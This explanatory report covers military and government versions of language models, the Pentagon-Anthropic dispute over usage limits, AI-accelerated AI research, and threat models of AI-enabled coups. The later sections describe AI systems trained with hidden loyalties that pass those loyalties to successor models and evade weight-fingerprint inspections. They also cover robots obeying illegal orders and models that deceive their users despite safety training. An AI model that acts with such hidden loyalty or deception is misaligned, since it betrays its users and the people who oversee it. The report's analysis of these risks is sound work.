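Claude Gov, the best-documented government version, shows how much a developer can change a model for a government without letting the government retrain it. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov's monitoring software only recorded a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive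 hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

An agency might want such a version because the ordinary model may refuse some of its prompts. This happened in 2025 to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, when it was using ordinary Claude. Anthropic then worked with its partners to adapt access to the agency's needs. An agency that studies dangerous diseases would gain a lot from this even if the model learned no new biology. Ending refusals had a similar effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

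Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as undisputed. The weights stayed fixed until an update, which replaced the whole model after the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers had tested the new one. So the Pentagon already had much of the independence of someone who had downloaded the weights, although being able to run a fixed model is not the same as being able to retrain it.

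*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. All four contracts provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other, so a company can learn what military users need even if it never trains models on their secrets.

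Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in a later document asking OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, so it is unclear what OpenAI agreed to. Even a draft, however, is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, which fine-tuning can deliver fairly cheaply.

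On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok. At the end of August, special versions of ChatGPT and Grok appeared on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* calls them ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, and describes ChatGPT Mil as a day-to-day assistant.

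Government models with special names may not have had special training. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls such models "military-tuned" without explaining what the tuning involved. It could mean new weights, or only different instructions, filters and hosting. Some government users simply get the commercial product on approved computers. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to government work through an authorised form of ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations.

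### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic was not part of the May agreements because its policy prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* reported that by February officials were pressing the leading developers to offer their models on classified networks with fewer restrictions on users.

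On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to label the company a risk to the military supply chain or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate, two threats that are hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

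The government's case is partly about democratic control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, and that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, adds that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it can create a risk even without intending sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander would have good reason to object.

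Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to use in combat without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. These offers are the strongest part of Anthropic's case because they show that it was not trying to trap the Pentagon as a customer.

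The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that heavily restricted models might shut down during an operation.

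Anthropic argues that this ruling exposes others to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

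The Pentagon has two better arguments than the fear of a remote off switch, which Anthropic did not have for Claude Gov. A model can refuse a task because of its training, and a contract cannot change the model's weights. A supplier can also decline to provide the next model, which matters because models become outdated within months. But under the Pentagon's terms, the law would be the only limit, and officials would often be the first to decide, in secret, what is legal. Anthropic's two prohibitions were an additional check on the state, but a weak one, because the company could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying them.

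By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, Michael told reporters, and users of Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, had switched months earlier. Michael said they preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he had spent months defending the decision to switch and had reason to describe it favorably. If the department did switch this easily, no single developer's government version had given it an advantage it could not get elsewhere.

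### Military models built on open weights

A government can avoid such disputes by starting from a model that anyone can download. The best-known examples differ more in their base models than in the evidence that they are useful.

| System | Base model | Builder | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | A Llama model with 13 billion weights | Chinese researchers, some at military institutes | None |
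| Chinese military projects since 2025 | Mostly DeepSeek, sometimes Qwen | Universities, arms makers and military buyers | Tenders, patents and demonstrations |
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Scale AI, an American contractor | Offered on secure government systems |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up | Test scores and planned trials |

In June 2024, Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama that they had adapted to answer military questions and help process intelligence. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters reported on the paper that November.

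ChatBIT was trained on only about 100,000 military dialogues. If each contained 500 tokens, the formula given earlier implies that one pass through them would take less than three hours on a single H100-speed chip and cost about $11 at November 2026 rental prices. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that a rival state can adapt released weights cheaply and against the developer's wishes, but it does little to show that doing so made that state's army stronger.

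Chinese researchers no longer need an American base model. In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. That comparison doesn't measure accuracy. Tenders show only what buyers want, and neither they nor the demonstrations establish that anyone has fine-tuned the model, since connecting an unmodified one to military software may be enough.

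Scale AI announced Defense Llama in November 2024, the same day Meta said it was opening its models to American national security agencies and their contractors. Scale said it had trained the model on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy, but it did not publish a comparison with the original Llama 3. Scale's advertisement showed the model answering a question about which bombs to use on a building. Weapons experts later told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. Scale presumably chose an answer it thought was good, though one bad answer does not prove that the model is useless.

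Small models make more sense where there is no outside connection. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b to run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a soldier could use it on a laptop, and an agency could run it on an isolated network without sending anything to OpenAI. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a version that the start-up EdgeRunner fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The paper reports that this version matched or beat GPT-5, with only a few exceptions, on four military tests covering subjects such as battlefield medicine and hacking. It also kept nearly all of the original model's general ability.

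EdgeRunner designed the military tests itself, and they measure knowledge rather than performance in the field. Still, the results resemble Cursor's. Wired reported in November 2025 that the US Army and Air Force planned to test the model.

### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

In March 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages, data that only a state could collect. Commercial models handled formal written Arabic well but were poor at the spoken dialects that the unit listens to. Reservists who had worked at large technology companies helped build the model.

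The evidence that the project existed is fairly good. Three former officials with knowledge of the project confirmed it, and a former military technologist had described it at a public conference. The investigation did not identify a base model, so the unit may have adapted an open one or trained its own. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the unit had deployed it. Sources said that the unit already used smaller AI systems to search intercepted messages, and that these had helped it identify people to arrest.

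A state can gain power in this way without the world's best model. The people whose calls it records have no similar model and cannot check what the state's model infers about them, so even the model's errors could harm them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services that Unit 8200 used, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing vast numbers of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft could not have cut off a model running on the unit's own machines.

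### How much advantage adapted models have given states

Most of the Pentagon's published figures count users, including people who use a chatbot only once to shorten an email. Martin reported that GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users by May 2026, and Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that it had almost 1.7 million by July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that the addition of ChatGPT and Grok let all 3 million military and civilian workers choose among several models. The department also said that the platform had cut many tasks from months to days, but it did not identify the tasks or compare the adapted models with ordinary ones.

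One official who spoke to Vincent thought that the government had worse AI tools than its own citizens. With a paid Claude subscription at home, the official could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to an inbox. This is one person's estimate for unclassified office work, but it suggests that a government can lose more from security rules than it gains from a specially tuned model.

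A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same old intelligence files, one group with the adapted model and the other with its base model, and compare their conclusions with what later happened. The developers would have to keep those outcomes out of the training data. An intelligence agency could run this test but, like a private firm, has little reason to publish the result. So the lack of published results is weak evidence that the models fail, and the contracts and prototypes are equally weak evidence that they work.

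### Smaller states and rivals

Open weights matter most to governments that lack Washington's power to make demands of OpenAI or Anthropic. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. Foreign customers saw the appeal of that control after Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026. But Grogan assumes that the government also has chips, engineers and electricity, and many states rent or import at least their chips. Grogan also claims that open models have reached the frontier, but the best of them still trail it by some months.

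A model that is a few months old may be much better than what a small country could build alone. In late 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Ukraine chose Google's open Gemma as the base for a national language model, which it can run on its own territory. Both projects are civilian, and neither country had to train a large model from scratch.

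The same releases help rival states. A Chinese research team built ChatBIT and an American contractor built Defense Llama from Meta's Llama family, which either could download. The two states then differ only in how well they adapt the models, and the larger state does not always have the best data for that. According to Reuters, a Ukrainian system had collected 2 million hours of battlefield drone video by December 2024, which its founder described as food for AI. Few richer armies have comparable footage of a war on that scale.

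## How could a private advantage become a danger to everyone else?

A private advantage becomes a danger to people in general only when others cannot match it, avoid it or hold its owner to account. A better model alone does not provide that kind of lead. Two million hours of drone video would help an army train a model, and thirty years of claims files would help an insurer, but neither dataset makes its owner a danger to everyone else. What else the owner needs depends on the kind of advantage.

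### Four kinds of advantage

| Advantage | What the owner needs besides a better model | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial edge | A product and customers | Competitors copy it, or a new general model overtakes it |
| Lasting market dominance | A way to renew the lead, such as customers' data, scarce chips or rules that keep others out | Competition law, cheaper substitutes |
| Military superiority | Weapons, factories, trained people and secure supplies | Rivals' rearmament, alliances, nuclear deterrence |
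| Control of a state | Command of soldiers and officials, or of machines that can replace them | Refusal by soldiers, officials, courts or the public |

Cursor has a commercial edge, but to dominate its market for years it would have to stay ahead each time a new general model arrived. High development costs can help a company stay ahead. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, a business in which huge upfront costs and a low cost per extra customer favour a single supplier. They also mention, without endorsing it, the possibility that an AI company with a lasting monopoly might outgrow the rest of the economy until it legally owned most of a country's resources.

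Military superiority requires a lead over other armed states, and even if a model designs a better drone, someone still has to manufacture it. Seizing power in one's own country is easier in some ways. Plotters don't have to be stronger than a foreign army, or even than the whole of their own, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene. They also don't need the world's best model, only a better one than their opponents at home have. A government with a mediocre model and control of the police could therefore be more dangerous to its citizens than a company with an excellent model and no armed force.

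### How a small group could take over a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, which they say is far more capable than the systems of April 2025. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to obey. In 1973 the American attorney general and then his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line obeyed, but the resignations caused an uproar. If AI systems did these jobs, a leader might never face a refusal. Forethought describes three ways this could help someone seize power.

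AI systems could be made openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, an army hurriedly buys robots as tension with a rival rises. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Some of the robots then carry out illegal orders.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty could appear to serve its users while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If AI systems already did the company's research and obeyed the executive, they could train the same loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually the company might supply such models to the armed forces.

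A few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities. Fewer companies might be able to build the best models, and fewer people inside each company might be allowed to use them. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to be more productive, and a president could demand it for national security. Researchers need strong models for their work today, but once AI does the research, even they might lose access and no longer know how good the newest model is.

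A group with such access could design new weapons, hack into the army's existing robots, or get help with an ordinary political takeover, including propaganda and advice on gaps in the constitution. The three risks also reinforce each other. The best hackers and AI researchers, human or artificial, could most easily hide a loyalty from everyone else.

### Where fine-tuning comes in

Fine-tuning matters most for giving a model a hidden loyalty. A developer could hide an instruction in the software around a model it hosts, but an army that runs the model on its own machines could find that instruction. A loyalty that remains when the army runs the model itself has to be in the weights, so somebody has to train it in.

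In April 2025, it would have been very difficult to train a model to be secretly loyal to a master without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained models to deceive, and Hubinger and colleagues had shown in 2024 that such behaviour could persist through safety training, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought also distinguishes a loyal model from one with a "trojan", which changes its behaviour on a few rare inputs. A loyal model would have to pursue its master's interests flexibly in situations that nobody had foreseen.

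Staff at AI companies often fine-tune models for research, so a run that trained in a secret loyalty would attract little attention. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, so that inspectors can detect later tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had trained in earlier. A LoRA adapter stored as a separate file would leave the base model's fingerprint unchanged, so inspectors would have to check every file that goes into the running system. Fine-tuning by customers on their own copies might not remove the loyalty if whoever trained it in had designed it to survive.

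Open loyalty takes less work because developers already train models to follow instructions, and a government can often decide through software settings whose instructions the model follows. Fine-tuning helps mainly by removing refusals, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss test. But commanders have ordinary reasons to want a model that rarely refuses, and such a model is not necessarily loyal to a particular person.

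Exclusive access does not require fine-tuning. Some employees of leading developers already have helpful-only models, and whoever allocates the chips can get better results from the same weights. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to about 80% when it used more computing power to answer. Letting everyone fine-tune last year's model would not remove these advantages.

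The worry about unequal power to fine-tune applies most directly to hidden loyalties. An owner could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people will rely on, and this would be dangerous even if the owner's own copy performed no better than theirs.

### Will there be fewer leading developers?

If many organisations had equally strong models, they could keep each other in check, but Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall. Training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. AI that does AI research might also give one developer a large lead, or a government might merge the leading projects to improve security or pool their chips. A developer with a large lead could then extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

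The same paper also lists reasons why the number might grow, but treats them as weaker. Epoch AI's data on the most expensive models includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty after 2020. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that a developer could get close to the leaders with relatively little computing power. Thieves might also spread strong models by stealing their weights, and higher profits might attract new companies.

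By their figures, the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a third of the leader's computing can match the leader's current model in about a year, and one with a ninth can do so in about two. The leader therefore has time to profit from a particular ability but can't keep it to itself for long.

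Followers have since done better than this rule implies, and the best open-weight models now trail the leading models by months. The group of leading companies has changed less. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and the same three companies make the strongest public models in December 2026. Forethought thinks that having several equal developers would still leave a serious risk from executives and officials, though the developers could at least audit each other's systems.

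### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead in time is worth more when the leader is moving faster. Suppose a developer is L months ahead of a rival that follows the same path, and is making progress at s times the old rate. Measured in months of progress at the old rate, its advantage is

lead in past progress = s × L

| Speed compared with the past | Worth of a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| The same | 4 months |
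| 1.3 times | About 5 months |
| 2 times | 8 months |
| 3 times | 1 year |
| 9 times | 3 years |

The last row matches an estimate by Davidson that Forethought cites. He estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automated AI research. In that case, a rival four months behind would be like someone with GPT-2 facing someone with ChatGPT, which launched three years after GPT-2's full release.

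The 40% applies only if full automation happens. It is not the probability of a coup, or even of one company getting that far ahead, since two companies might automate their research at almost the same time.

The formula also assumes that the rival speeds up later than the leader. Suppose the rival is four months behind when the leader gets a new model that doubles the speed of research, and the leader keeps it private. In the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight, while the rival, still at the old speed, reaches the point where the leader began. The rival now has a model good enough to double its own speed. It remains four months behind the leader, but closing that gap would have taken eight months at the old speed.

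If the leader sells access to the model on the first day, and the rival can use it for research, both double their speed. The gap stays at four months of progress at the old speed, which the rival can now cover in two months. If the rival never speeds up, the gap grows by a month every month and reaches 16 months after a year. Early access to a model that helps with AI research can therefore matter far more than early access to one that is only good at office work.

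### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most thorough evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

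The main published calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

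Lorica also notes that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Tests with clear answers are also of little use for judging the vaguer parts of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found a clear acceleration in several measures, includes the same warning about work that is hard to check.

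Outsiders can't examine the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Even the published result depends on models the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A rival or regulator watching public releases could therefore misjudge both the size of a lead and how fast it was growing.

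If overall progress has doubled, the effect on researchers must be larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. In her model, a developer's progress has two sources:

growth in ability = growth from better software + growth from more computing

Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four while computing still adds one, software has to add three, so it must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for their experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally,

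rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

Tripling the rate with the same computing then takes nine times as much labour. Under different assumptions, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine. She raises this to roughly ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because staff cannot observe how quickly they would have worked without AI, and the answer depends heavily on METR's uncertain figure. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same simple model gives software progress 1.6 times as fast and about 2.6 times as much labour. Cotra warns that the gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,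 but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by then. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

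In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave a very different account, describing no significant speed-up in the company's progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

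On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here refers to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) makes clear that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

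Both of Google's statements could be true. The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and AI may have helped it finish them sooner without raising the yearly rate of progress. That rate may also have changed after October. But an executive's remarks about a successful run of products are weaker evidence than a measured index. Anthropic had reason to look fast, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, though it did not control METR's conclusions. If both companies were right about October, one leading developer was speeding up and another was not, and that difference can turn a small lead into a large one.

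### Howard's proposal of June 2026

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, whose 2023 essay predicted this feedback loop, proposed a way to break it. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else would have access to it. In a Twitter thread that Willison quotes, Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the reverse by using its top model for its own research and threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard said the proposal was for people who say they want to slow self-improvement, whereas he would rather open it up to as many people as possible.

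The frontier would probably keep advancing. If the leader stops developing new models while its rivals use its best one, a rival may soon build a better one. That company then becomes the leader and has to stop in turn, and the others use its model to overtake it. This might well prevent any company from keeping a long lead, because rivals would benefit from each new model immediately. It would slow progress only if the rivals also held back.

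Howard's rule would also be difficult to enforce. A company could keep its strongest model off the rankings, or argue that a programmer's request was routine maintenance and not frontier research. Inspectors would need to see how the company used its models internally, and METR got that kind of access only with Anthropic's permission. The leading company would also be paying to develop a model that helped its competitors more than itself, so it might prefer to rank a close second.

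The word "access" is also unclear, since it may or may not include the right to retrain the model. Giving everyone access to an unrestricted model would also help the hackers whom developers were trying to keep out with their restricted releases in 2026. But Howard's rule does target the use of a model that could widen a lead fastest, and it leaves the leader free to sell the model for all other uses.

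### A weakness in the internet's encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Knowledge of these weaknesses could be dangerous to almost everybody. They lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies had told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

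The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. But they moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Even if the companies are completely trustworthy, they know more than their customers, such as a bank that has been told to hurry but not which of its systems are affected.

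Outsiders have little information for judging the danger. Three American agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The confirmation makes it unlikely that the announcement was exaggerated, but it came from another government agency with privileged information.

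Knowledge of the weaknesses is valuable even to someone who never attacks a computer. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. A trader who knew the answer could profit from it. An intelligence agency with a practical method might be able to read encrypted messages it had recorded years ago. No public evidence suggests that anyone has done either.

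Secrecy is also justified here, because publishing the methods would let attackers use them before most organisations could replace the affected cryptography. The holders warned the public, and a defence already existed. But others may soon discover the secret, since two laboratories found the weaknesses independently and warned in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The companies attributed the discoveries to tests of unreleased models and did not mention any special fine-tuning, so the public evidence suggests that the advantage came from access to those models rather than from fine-tuning.

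### What stands in the way

A takeover requires much more than such a secret. One obstacle is that rivals often catch up within months. Anthropic expected many companies to match Mythos Preview in six to 12 months. A short lead could still be enough for a group that was ready to act, since an attacker may need an unknown software flaw for only one night. But the plotters would have to know that their lead was large enough, and they can't see their rivals' unreleased models.

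Government institutions can also resist a company that tries to seize power. In June 2026 one order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone. A company that the state can stop so easily is far from able to rule it. But the order came from the executive branch, which also controls military contracts and helps decide who gets early access to new models. Forethought names heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The government's powers over developers would protect a country better against a chief executive who wanted to seize power than against a president who did. Courts and legislators would have to stop the president, and nine months after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the courts still had not settled whether the designation was legal.

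Plotters who wanted to replace soldiers with machines in a coup would also have to obtain the machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate. Mass production might reduce that to under $1, but would first require building factories and solving many technical problems. Large construction projects take time and are hard to hide, which gives others a chance to object. Some routes to power need less hardware. Plotters could try to hack autonomous weapons that an army had already bought, and an elected leader who wanted to weaken the constitution would mostly need surveillance, propaganda and good legal advice.

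Even an organisation with the hardware needs time to turn an ability into results. The first Mythos partners found flaws faster than they could repair them, and government staff have struggled to get strong models to work with their email. Such delays generally protect everyone else, but in cryptography they help the attacker. Someone with the method could begin a practical attack immediately, while defenders would have to replace software and equipment across the economy.

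The need for human cooperation seems to be the most important obstacle, because it can stop a would-be dictator who already has plenty of weapons. A government could also reduce that need gradually and legally by giving the work of clerks, analysts and guards to models that rarely refuse orders. Ordinary fine-tuning might be enough if nobody outside the government could check whose orders the models prioritize. The government would not need the world's best model or a lead over any foreign rival.

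## Does releasing the weights to everyone remove the advantage?

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to the same model, but many people still lack the chips, data and staff to adapt it as well as a rich owner can. Jeremy Howard's proposal to give everybody the full model would therefore greatly reduce the leaders' advantage if most of it came from the model itself, but much less if it came from what they can add to the model.

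### Both gaps measured in months

Suppose an insider's base model is M months ahead of the best one that outsiders can obtain. Fine-tuning adds the equivalent of a months of general progress for the insider and b months for the outsiders. Then

lead while the model is closed = M + a − b

lead once its weights are public = a − b

In an invented example, the insider's base model is six months ahead, and fine-tuning adds four months for the insider and two for outsiders. While the model is closed, the insider leads by 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 months. After release, everyone starts from the same model, and the lead falls to 4 − 2 = 2 months. Both figures depend on the outsiders' resources.

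| Outsider | Months added by fine-tuning | Lead over it while closed | Lead over it after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Firm with some data and engineers | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Hospital that uses the model unmodified | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| School that cannot afford to run it | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Releasing the weights moves everyone who can run the model forward by six months. The rival laboratory catches up completely, but the hospital is still four months behind. The school can now legally download the model, but it gains nothing because it can't run it.

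Release also helps little when most of the insider's lead comes from fine-tuning rather than the base model. If an intelligence service has a base model only one month ahead, but gains ten months by training it on intercepted calls while outsiders gain two from their own fine-tuning, release cuts its lead from nine months to eight. But an outsider with unusually good data might gain five months from fine-tuning where the insider gains four. That outsider would trail by five months while the model was closed and lead by one month once the weights were public.

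These sums rest on the assumption that fine-tuning adds as much to a strong model as to a weak one, which isn't always true. Training on hacking puzzles hardly improved gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already worked hard on the skills involved. The sums also treat release as a single event, but a developer that publishes each model only when its successor is ready always keeps a model gap. Moonshot's gap was short. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It kept the promise, so paying customers had the model for twelve days before anyone outside Moonshot could retrain it.

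### How far behind the open models are

In late 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed model by about three months on general tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

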